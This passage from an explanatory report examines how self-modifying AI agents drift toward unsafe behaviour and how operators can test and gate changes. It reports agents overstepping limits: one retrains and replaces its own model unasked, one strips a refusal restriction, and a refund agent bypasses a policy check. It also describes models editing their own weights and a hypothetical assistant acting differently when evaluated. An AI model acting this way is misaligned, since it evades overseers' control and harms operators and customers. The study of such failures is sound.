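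Shao and colleagues also let the same model accumulate memory, and its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. They conclude that the model was more vulnerable to changes in workflow. The attack success rate and the proportional fall in refusals support this, but the refusal rate fell by more percentage points with memory (34.4, against 30.7 with workflow changes). The two refusal rates also differed by ten points before anything had evolved, although the model and the requests were the same. Differences in set-up alone can evidently shift the rate that much, so an operator cannot use the comparison to decide which part to guard first.

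### Tools

An agent that writes its own tools may write a faulty one, or use a sound one for the wrong task. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks, each aimed at a known type of software vulnerability. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second gave the agent a chance to reuse the tool where security mattered, for example on an archive that might contain a file path crafted to overwrite the computer's password file.

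Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the tool was vulnerable. In the others, the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro again judged the results. Human judges checked the results for two models, with Cohen's kappas of 0.72 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

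The 65.5% figure does not measure drift as the memory and workflow results do, because there is no comparison figure for an agent that solves the second task without a stored tool. Such an agent might also write vulnerable code. The agent's instructions also promised a reward for creating helpful tools, so it had more reason to write them than many agents would have.

One of the researchers' additional examples shows how a tool can become harmful without changing. An agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postal codes that could identify the patients. A list of tools should therefore include the kind of data each one was written for.

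Shao and colleagues tested how agents handle tools from outside by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asking six models to package them as tools. Qwen3-235B refused most often, rejecting 7.28% of the samples, while GPT-4o refused 0.27%. But the models were instructed to rely mainly on each project's readme file and to use the code only for reference, so a model that followed the instructions had little reason to look where the malicious code was.

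### Weights

Absolute Zero trains a model without outside data. The model sets itself coding problems, solves them, and receives a reward when a program confirms that its answers are correct. Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. The two coding models declined far more on RedCode-Gen, a set of harmful coding requests, with the larger model's refusal rate falling from 32.5% to 5.0%. Harmful requests that resemble the training tasks may therefore reveal a greater loss of safety than a general test does.

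The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two of the models, testing every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, and no single step accounted for the decline.

The researchers found nothing harmful in the problems that the model had set itself. They also used the model's correct solutions to train a fresh copy of the 7B coding model, by a standard method that imitates examples without using rewards. This copy's safe rate on HarmBench was 52.25%, compared with 70.5% for the original model and 63.5% for the Absolute Zero version. The researchers suspect that training for any task can weaken safety training that was shallow to begin with, but they call this comparison preliminary.

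Results from SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, are harder to interpret. After training on tasks matched to its ability, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of 140 test cases, up from 39.5%. It had also become much more competent, with its success rate on tasks in one code editor rising from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that completes more tasks overall will also complete more harmful ones. But there is also direct evidence that it became less cautious. The trained agent put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, which the original agent had refused to do.

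### Partial fixes

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each part. For memory, they told the agent that its notes were for reference only and that it must decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the ensemble step to avoid unsafe answers. For the weights, they trained the model further on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. For outside tools, they told the agent to judge whether a project was safe before packaging it.

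| Part | Measure | Before any change | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights (7B base model) | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Outside tools (Qwen3-235B) | Malicious projects refused | no earlier version | 7.28% | 69.0% |

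The remedies for memory and workflow each restored about a quarter of the lost refusals. Further training restored nearly three quarters of the loss on HarmBench, but that loss was only 4.5 points, and the remaining gap is five requests out of 400. The memory instruction did not reduce SE-Agent's performance, as it still solved 60% of its software problems. In the 40 cases with misleading histories, the instruction lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%, compared with zero when the agent had no memory.

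For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers propose scanning each new one for vulnerabilities and having a second model check it again at each reuse, but they did not test this.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding examples of refusing harmful tasks to the agent's memory. With GPT-4o, these examples largely prevented the rise in attack success, even when the memory also contained examples of harmful tasks that the agent had carried out. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse. An operator who adds such examples has to measure both attack success and how many harmless tasks the agent completes.

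Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages may not hold for current models. The direction of the results is better supported, because two research groups found it across several agent designs and models from several companies.

### Parts that nobody meant to be changeable

In all these experiments, the designers decided which part the agent could change. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that changed a part nobody had mentioned.

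Irregular, an AI security lab, hosted a single open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) and used it in two roles. One instance ran an application that translated plain requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. Another ran a coding agent that maintained the application. The model had never seen kelp, so the application initially scored 0%.

TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as one of Alibaba's Qwen series and quotes the request given to the agent. According to the request, users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries, and the agent was to make sure the assistant handled them, with full access to the command line. The agent decided that the model was the problem, so it trained the model further and replaced the old version with the new one, although it could have changed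 the application's code instead. The agent and the assistant loaded the same model files, so the agent had also replaced the model that future copies of itself would run on.

Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose training if they could reach the weights and training tools, and less likely if the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, although they did not always complete the replacement.

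The new model could pick up secrets from its training data along with the repair. The researchers had planted six invented secrets in material that ended up in that data. According to TechRadar, the updated model could reproduce three of them without access to the source: a fake access key, an email address and a home address.

In another test, the researchers first trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model, which removed the restriction. This is less surprising than the kelp result, because the agent did roughly what it was asked to do. But the restriction disappeared from every service that used the model, which nobody had asked for.

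Irregular recommends that operators control whether a task may include changing the model, and how staff evaluate and approve the resulting model. Training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate engineering work, but an agent that can do both can make a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. To apply this recommendation, an operator can give a maintenance agent read-only access to the weights and withhold permission to deploy a model. Giving the agent and the application separate copies of the model would also prevent a repair to one copy from altering the other. Telling the agent not to change the model is also worthwhile, but it works only if the agent obeys.

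### Models that edit their own weights

A model with access to its own weights can change them without training tools. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, access to its weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python workspace that blocked training. The model could inspect its weights, write new numbers into a copy, and run itself up to 20 times to see what an edit did. In the main series of sessions, the researchers' software tested the final edit once on problems the model could not read, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

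In eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It simply increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers reached the length limit unfinished. Another edit gained 4.0 points. The third gained only 0.5 points, which could be chance, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Every session started from the original weights, so the gains cannot be added together.

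The smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4-billion-weight model broke itself but withdrew its edits. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not have shown a loss.

In a second experiment, a single repair both helped and harmed a model. Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of weights with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix (a table of weights) and submitted a repair that raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair changed that matrix and 19 healthy ones. When the researchers applied only the change to the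 damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes had lowered it by 22 points. The model submitted them because the repair as a whole scored better than the damaged copy.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the method to an agent that acts in an environment and edits its own weights at night. The agent, again with 27 billion weights, looked through its own record and found a habit that wasted about a third of its steps. It reduced the habit with a small change to one early layer. It kept that edit on later nights and rejected the others, without human intervention. Fan and colleagues are more cautious about deployment. They want people to evaluate every self-modified model for safety as well as task performance, and a person to confirm it before use.

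Another model can change a model's weights. The Rio Times describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In an inventory, the weights therefore count as changeable by any person or program that can write to the file that stores them.

### An inventory for the refund agent

Suppose the online shop hosts an open model itself, and a coding agent running on the same model maintains the shop's software. The table lists what the shop might find if it checked actual permissions before tightening any. "Reversible" means only that staff can restore an earlier version. Restoring it does not recover refunds already paid and may leave traces of the change in other parts of the system.

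Besides the model, memory, tools and workflow, the list needs rows for the rating formula, the policy check, the test conversations and the deployment settings. Shao and colleagues' deployment checklist calls for human review of any attempt to modify an agent's goals or safety constraints, which here are the rating formula and the policy check. The test conversations determine what the shop notices, and the deployment settings determine what reaches customers.

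| Part | Who or what can write to it | Versioned? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Engineers; the coding agent, through the command line | No, a new file replaces the old one under the same name | Only if someone has kept a copy |
| Instructions | Engineers; the coding agent | Yes, in the code repository | Yes |
| Memory notes | The refund agent, after each conversation; customers, indirectly, through what they write and how they rate | No, new notes overwrite old ones | No, staff can delete a note but cannot restore an earlier state |
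| Retrieval settings | Engineers; the coding agent | Yes | Yes |
| Tools written by the agent | The refund agent; the coding agent | Yes | Yes |
| Outside software that the tools use | Its publishers, whenever it updates automatically | No, the shop takes the latest release | Only if the publisher still offers the old release |
| Workflow | The refund agent; the coding agent | Yes | Yes |
| Policy check and refund limit | Engineers; the coding agent; the refund agent, indirectly, by changing when the check runs or which tool pays | Yes for the rule, no for whether it runs | Yes |
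| Rating formula | Engineers; the coding agent | Yes | Yes |
| Customer ratings | Customers | Yes, with dates | No, the agent has already learned from them |
| Test conversations | Engineers; the coding agent | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions and deployment settings | Engineers; the coding agent | No | Only by hand, from memory |

The shop would start with the rows where an agent can make changes that staff cannot undo. It can remove the coding agent's permission to overwrite the weights and deployment settings, and keep a copy of both. The refund agent has to keep writing to its memory, so the shop would save a dated copy before each update. The refund agent also bypassed the policy check by changing the workflow. Moving the check and the total limit for each order into the payment service, where neither agent can write, would prevent this.

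## Testing before release, and what a pass says about later versions

Suppose the online shop tested its refund agent on 300 conversations before release and found no wrongful refunds. Suppose also that the conversations were a fair sample of what customers were writing at the time, and that staff judged each one correctly. The result is then useful evidence about the version tested, but weaker evidence about the version running three months later. How much weaker depends on what changed in between.

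### What a clean test still allows

If an agent fails on a share $p$ of its tasks, the chance that $n$ independent trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons reporting more than 30 operations without a complication.

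| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The shop's agent may never fail, so the upper bound is not an estimate of its failure rate. But an agent that failed 100 times a day would still pass the shop's test about one time in 20.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can show at best that a model complies with fewer than one in 174. Kaur concludes that tests of this size are adequate for failures that happen about 1% of the time but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

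The rule also assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many variants of a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a template. If the shop wrote its 300 conversations as 25 variants of each of 12 templates, and $\rho$ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test is equivalent to about 88 independent conversations, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as approximate, but clustering always makes a result with no failures less informative.

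A small test can reveal more if the tester measures the probability of failure instead of counting failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful response. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But such a forecast describes the model tested, so the tester would need a new one after a change that affected the model's responses.

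### Small risks over a long lineage

Now let the agent modify itself, and suppose that each change it adopts has a 1% chance of bringing in a harmful effect that nobody notices. After $k$ independent changes, the chance that at least one did so is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

This is about 10% after 10 changes, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200. To keep it below 5% over 100 changes, the shop would have to reduce the chance per change to about one in 2,000.

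Operators seldom know the chance that a given change will cause harm, and a good record is not enough to establish it. If staff had thoroughly examined 300 past changes and found no harm, then by the rule of three the chance could still be 1% per change. At that rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 changes causes harm.

The 63% figure is the chance that the lineage picked up a harmful effect at some point. The current version may no longer have that effect, because a later change may have removed it. Similar changes tend to go wrong together, so a run with no harmful change is more likely than the formula implies.

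More seriously, the formula counts only changes that are harmful by themselves, whereas the refund agent's unchecked refunds came from two changes acting together. A hundred changes form 4,950 pairs. If each pair independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of interacting badly, the chance of at least one bad interaction is about 39%, even if every change is harmless alone.

### The winner's score

A self-modifying system also chooses among versions by their scores, and the best score in a group is partly luck. Suppose an agent writes 50 versions of itself, each of which would succeed on half of all tasks in the long run, and tests each on 100 tasks. The scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version scores about 61%. In use, it will still succeed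 only half the time.

More tasks reduce the exaggeration. With 10,000 tasks per version, the winner scores about 51%. The exaggeration is also smaller if the versions share most of their code, because they then tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Selection can undermine a clean safety test in the same way. A version that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without a failure. If the loop tries 50 such versions and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. The shop would then have a clean test result for an agent that fails 100 times a day. To interpret a pass, an auditor needs to know how many versions the loop tried before one passed.

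### Situations the test never sampled

The audited version never offered a refund that the customer hadn't requested, so the shop's 300 test conversations didn't cover that situation. If a later version made such offers in 2% of 10,000 daily conversations, and half of those offers ended in a wrongful payment, the shop would make 100 wrongful payments a day.

In this example, the agent's own behaviour created the new situations, while the customers stayed the same. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes this feedback in general terms. A system's actions affect the situations it meets next, either because users react to them or because the system chooses its own next step, such as which tool to call.

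Tests may also differ from real use before the system is modified. Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison cannot show how well the test prompts represent real attacks. Regardless of this measurement, a clean result on one mix of tasks puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix unless something links the two. Programs may even respond to the difference between testing and use, as the Avida programs did when they stopped copying themselves under test.

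### No program can check every modification

No checking program can decide, for every possible program, whether it obeys the refund limit, so checking the code of each new version cannot always replace sampling.

To see why, suppose such a checker existed and was always right. Take any program P and build an agent that first runs P, sealed off from the payment system, and then pays a customer $120 without approval. If P eventually finishes, the agent breaks the limit. If P runs forever, the agent never reaches the payment. Checking the agent would therefore show whether P ever finishes.

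In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program P, whether P will eventually finish. Given any program meant to do this, somebody can write a second program that runs the first one on the second program's own code. The second program then loops forever if the answer is that it will finish, and stops if the answer is that it will not, so either answer is wrong.

The argument is not specific to refunds. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no general method can decide from a program's code whether what it computes has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The result does not cover properties of how the code is written.

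Fred Cohen, a pioneer in the study of computer viruses, used a more direct contradiction in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He imagined a program that runs a virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is not a virus, so whatever the detector reports about this program is false.

Cohen then extended the argument to two versions of one program, which is close to an auditor's problem. Each version runs a supposed equivalence checker to test whether the two behave alike. If the checker returns yes, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it returns no, neither prints anything, so they behave alike. Therefore, no checker can decide in every case whether a descendant behaves the same as the audited version.

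### What an operator can still prove

These proofs show that every checker fails on some program, but not necessarily on one that an operator is likely to meet. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and Cohen noted that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that can detect it.

The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains that real computers have a finite number of states, so a checker could in theory run a program until it stopped or repeated a state. This is impractical because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has $2^{131072}$ possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

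A more practical approach is for a checker to reject every change it cannot prove safe. It will reject some safe changes, but it will not pass one that breaks the property.

Such proofs are easier to find if the agent has to write its changes in a restricted language. Suppose the shop only allowed workflows built from approved steps, with at most ten yes-or-no branches and no loops. A workflow would then have at most 1,024 paths, and a short program could confirm that every path to a payment goes through the policy check first. That program would have rejected the refund agent's third change, which opened a path around the check.

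The shop can also limit what a change can affect. If the payment service enforces the refund limit, no change to the agent can break that limit unless the agent has another way to pay. Staff then have to verify one fixed program instead of every later version of the agent. Evans sees no theoretical reason why controls that watch and restrict behaviour could not be perfect. The difficulty is defining harmful behaviour precisely enough to block it without blocking useful work.

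Finally, an operator can require a change to come with a formal proof that the changed program has the required property. Checking such a proof is mechanical, even though no general method can find one for every program that has the property.

All four approaches need a property that can be stated exactly, such as "No order receives more than $50 without staff approval". For vaguer properties, such as "The agent treats customers honestly", the operator still depends mainly on samples of behaviour.

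### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a self-modifying system that relies on proof for every change. The machine starts with a proof searcher, which systematically tries out ways of constructing proofs, and a set of axioms, or formal starting assumptions, that describe its hardware, its initial code and the utility function it is supposed to maximise. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the searcher, but only after proving that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to look for another. Schmidhuber can therefore show that each rewrite is globally optimal, as measured by the machine's utility function.

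To have this guarantee, a refund agent would need axioms about how customers write, complain and rate conversations, and its proofs would hold only as far as those axioms were true. It would also never adopt a change that had no proof, even if the change worked well in every trial. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, written in 2006, acknowledges that no practical implementation existed and that one would probably need a careful choice of axioms and proof searcher. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from this design but judges its changes by benchmark scores rather than proofs.

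Proof does not correct a bad fitness measure either. If the utility function measured customer ratings, and the axioms correctly stated that customers like receiving money, the machine might prove that giving $120 refunds was useful.

### The Oxford argument

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by Fazl Barez, considers how self-modification would affect official safety testing. Today, a government institute tests a fixed model and the developer releases that same model, so the institute's findings apply until the next update. If the model instead adjusted its weights after conversations with users, those users would soon be dealing with a version that the institute had never tested.

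Barez illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. The essay gives three hypothetical accounts of what might happen over the following six months:

- CodeBot talks with security researchers about software flaws for legitimate reasons, and becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so CodeBot learns to refuse less often.
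- CodeBot learns to recognise questions that sound like an evaluation, and answers them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users.

The essay reports no observed cases of any of these, and it acknowledges that leading models did not yet learn continually at scale. In January 2026, Barez thought continual learning at that scale was still fairly distant.

The essay limits its argument to changes in weights because staff can delete a harmful document from memory, whereas nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good reason to expect weight changes to be harder to undo, but a test result can also go out of date when only an agent's memory changes. SE-Agent's refusals fell by nearly half while its weights stayed the same.

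But the claim that evaluations "break" is too strong. Correcting one delivery date in the refund agent's memory would leave almost all of the shop's evidence valid, while adding a new payment tool would invalidate most of the evidence about payments. Barez suggests letting a system change by a measured amount from its evaluated state before someone must evaluate it again. That proposal makes sense only if test results carry over, at least roughly, to similar versions.

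### Rerunning the tests after every change

The shop can repeat its 300 conversations whenever the agent changes. This would give each version its own result and catch many regressions in the situations the conversations cover.

Barez warns that a system that keeps learning during evaluations may learn to pass them. An operator can largely avoid this by testing a copy of the agent and then discarding it. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly recommend switching off a system's learning during testing.

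Passing the same 300 conversations 100 times is not equivalent to passing 30,000 different trials, because any situation missing from the first run is missing from all of them. Repeating the tests also doesn't stop risk from accumulating. If one proposed change in ten is harmful and the tests catch nine-tenths of those, roughly 1% of proposed changes are harmful and go undetected. At that rate, the chance of at least one such change in 100 is about 63%.

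A short test can also easily miss a modest decline. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes just as many. In 300 conversations, the better version would fail 1.5 times on average and the worse one three times, so chance could easily hide or reverse the difference.

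Another difficulty arises when the loop uses the repeated test to choose its changes. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, using a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight modifications in each of 200 rounds, and the loop chose which to keep by testing them on the same 2,000 examples every round. The researchers then checked every adopted change on 50,000 examples not used in the search.

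An experiment compared several rules for adopting changes, with 30 runs of each. The simplest rule adopted the best-scoring candidate whenever it beat the current version. Of about 390 changes adopted under this rule, 75 were false improvements, meaning they brought no improvement on new examples. The worst rule had a false-improvement rate of 20.7%. Increasing the test set to 10,000 examples hardly helped the simplest rule, which still adopted 71 false improvements.

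Sun and colleagues identify three causes: choosing the best of several candidates, testing many times, and designing new candidates based on earlier results on the same examples. Using fresh examples in every round would remove only the last.

Even so, the final programs were better. Under the simplest rule, accuracy on the new examples rose by 7.04 percentage points, and the reused examples overstated the gain by only 0.43 points. Rerunning the tests therefore worked fairly well for the measured score, at least on this one prediction task. The false improvements matter more for behaviour that the score leaves out, because each is a change that brings no benefit and may still have side effects. At these rates, 15 to 20 of every 100 changes a loop adopts may be false improvements. Sun and colleagues also devised a statistical rule for accepting changes, and it accepted no false improvements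 in these runs. However, its guarantee covers only the measured score, and they leave safety to future work.

Some systems change too often to be retested after every update. Suppose the shop's agent kept a separate memory for each customer and updated it after every conversation. With 10,000 conversations a day, it would produce 10,000 new versions, and checking them all would take three million test conversations. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every learning step ideal but infeasible for systems that adapt this often and to individual users.

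One position paper proposes testing how a system develops. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long simulated histories, let them learn, and pause at intervals to measure their behaviour. The results would also help to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy's behaviour will change. The paper reports no trial of the idea and names two serious obstacles. Tiny differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour later, which would defeat long-range prediction. The system might also have a harmful pattern of behaviour that arises only from rare histories and seldom goes away.

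The rule of three quantifies the second obstacle. Kaur warns against counting related probes as separate trials, and the same is true of repeated measurements of one simulated history. If evaluators run 30 histories and test each at ten points, they have 30 independent trials, not 300. Even if all 30 end well, nearly one in ten of the histories that customers produce could still end badly.

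## Deciding whether to adopt a change

After retesting, somebody still has to decide which proposed versions to adopt. A gate is a check that a change must pass before the system adopts it. The refund agent had a simple gate based on ratings and conversation length, and all three changes that led to the $120 refund passed it. A better gate has to separate real improvements from lucky scores and weigh what a change breaks against what it fixes.

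### Keeping a change when the score rises

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model rewrite the harness it runs in while its weights stay fixed. The model studies its failures on one set of tasks, the held-in set, and proposes several small edits. Software then tests each edit on the held-in tasks and on a held-out set whose records the model never reads. An edit passes if the success rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

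Success rates rose on both sets in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, MiniMax M2.5's success rate on the held-out set rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. Results on the held-out tasks also determined which edits passed, so these figures probably overstate the final harnesses' performance somewhat.

A rule that adopts any edit with a higher total score can accept one that fixes six tasks and breaks five. It can also accept an edit that scored higher by chance. ZayxShawn (2026) tested this in *PACE*, using small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts a separate language model kept editing. The loop kept a new prompt if it scored higher on 40 maths problems, and ZayxShawn then checked each adopted prompt on 120 fresh problems. When the proposals included one large, known improvement, 30% to 42% of the adopted changes brought no gain on the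 fresh problems. When no large improvement was available, the loop still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them brought no gain.

ZayxShawn's alternative runs the current version and the candidate on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. The candidate's stake starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the candidate is right, and halves whenever only the current version is right. The loop adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. This takes eight wins if the candidate has no losses, and ten if it has one.

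If the candidate is no better than the current version, it should win at most half of these contests, so the expected stake never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the tester checks it after every problem. In the experiment with the known improvement, this gate let through that improvement and almost no other changes.

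The 5% limit applies to each candidate, so a loop that tries 100 useless candidates could still adopt about five. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that divides one error budget across the whole run, giving each successive edit a smaller share. Shares of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, for example, never add up to more than 5%. When the evidence is insufficient, the gate keeps the current version. But a correction across rounds can be too cautious. When ZayxShawn tried one, it sometimes rejected the only real improvement.

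### Weighing gains against losses

These tests show whether the total score rose. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the change in that score into gains on tasks the agent currently fails and changes on tasks it currently handles, which the paper calls retained tasks.

Suppose each attempt at a task earns a reward between 0 and 1. For task $t$, let $g(t)$ be the candidate's average reward minus the current agent's. The overall gain is the average of $g(t)$ over all the tasks users bring. Let $\psi(t)$ be the chance that the current agent fails task $t$. Since $\psi(t)$ and $1-\psi(t)$ add up to 1, the gain splits into two parts:

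$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{E}[\psi(t)\,g(t)] + \mathrm{E}[(1-\psi(t))\,g(t)]$$

The first part, $L$, is the contribution from failed tasks. The second is the contribution from retained tasks, which equals $(1-Z)$ times the average change on those tasks, where $Z$ is the current failure rate.

That average could be positive or negative. A cautious operator measures the size of the change on each retained task, ignoring its direction, and requires the average size to be at most $\delta$. In the worst case every change is a loss, so the average change is $-\delta$. Therefore

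$$\text{gain} \geq L - (1-Z)\,\delta$$

Suppose the shop's agent fails 300 of 1,000 conversations, so $Z$ is 0.3. A candidate fixes 50 of the failures, so $L$ is 0.05. If the shop allows an average change of 0.04 on the other 700 conversations, the candidate can turn at most 28 of them into failures. The guaranteed gain is $0.05 - 0.7 \times 0.04 = 0.022$, or 22 conversations in 1,000.

### Two gates and a margin for error

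The shop can only estimate these quantities from a sample. Cai and colleagues' two-gate rule sets a minimum $\tau$ for the estimated contribution from failed tasks and a maximum $\delta$ for the estimated change on retained tasks. A candidate must meet both, and the guaranteed gain must stay positive after allowing for error:

$$\tau - \varepsilon_L - (1-\hat{Z}+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D) > 0$$

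Here $\hat{Z}$ is the estimated failure rate, and each $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely error in one of the three estimates. In the earlier example, where $\tau = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.04$ and $\hat{Z} = 0.3$, errors of 0.01 in the contribution, 0.01 in the retained change and 0.002 in the failure rate reduce the guaranteed gain from 0.022 to about 0.005. If all three errors double, the guaranteed gain falls to −0.012 and the gate rejects the same candidate.

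Under the paper's general formula, an operator needs about 18,400 runs of a single task to estimate an agent's average reward on that task to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The operator also needs fresh test data after each adoption, because the old data describe the previous agent's failures and were already used to help select its successor.

Cai and colleagues tested a gate with an ordinary amount of data on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. An agent proposed 288 modifications under three procedures. The gate tested each on 48 problems, and only two passed. When the researchers ran the candidates on other problems, about a third appeared to meet the same target, and one rejected candidate had a confirmed gain of at least 5.5 percentage points. The experiment shows how seldom a small test can justify adoption, but it does not demonstrate the guarantee, because its target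 allowed an average change of 0.50 on retained tasks. With a target that loose, the bound can guarantee a gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of the time.

The two-gate rule also has a ceiling. An agent whose average reward is $J$ can gain at most $1-J$, but the rule demands a contribution larger than $(1-Z)\delta$ plus an allowance for error. Once the agent is good enough, no candidate can meet that demand. The rule can approve a change only while

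$$J < 1-(1-Z)\,\delta-\varepsilon_{\Sigma}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\Sigma}$ combines the measurement errors. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, then $J$ is $1-Z$. With $\delta = 0.04$ and no measurement error at all, the rule stops approving changes when the failure rate falls to about 3.8%.

Lowering $\delta$ raises the ceiling, but more candidates will then fail the second gate. Cai and colleagues' other remedy is to subtract the losses the tester measures on retained tasks, rather than the largest change allowed. If the agent fails 3% of tasks and a candidate halves that without breaking anything, the candidate contributes 0.015, but the two-gate rule would require more than 0.039. The candidate can pass the alternative rule if the measurement errors are small enough. But the required testing grows as the agent improves. In the worst case, the number of test runs rises at least in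 inverse proportion to the remaining gap, so halving the gap doubles the minimum number of runs.

### What the bound does not protect

The bound protects only average task reward. Cai and colleagues prove this with an example in which two agents give entirely different outputs but earn identical rewards, so the measured change on retained tasks is zero. If the shop's reward is the customer's rating, an agent that explains a delay well and one that gives away \$120 may both earn five stars, and the gate will treat them as equivalent.

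Even a small error in the reward can cancel the guarantee. If the reward differs from what the operator values by up to $\epsilon$ on any outcome, the true gain may be as much as $2\epsilon$ smaller than the calculated gain. An error of 0.011 could therefore remove the whole 0.022 in the earlier example.

A change can also stay within a limit on the average and still cause a large loss in a small group. If 5% of the retained conversations concern cancelled orders, those conversations could change by as much as 0.80 on average while the overall average changes by only 0.04. The shop would need a separate limit for each group it wants to protect, with enough test conversations in each.

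Finally, the bound assumes that the agent does not influence which tasks arrive. An agent that becomes generous with refunds may attract more refund requests. Cai and colleagues derive a correction for this, but to use it, a shop would have to specify before deployment the most that demand could shift, which would be hard.

For these reasons, behaviour such as respecting the refund limit needs its own pass-or-fail test. A high reward should not make up for failing it.

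### Sixteen evolved agents

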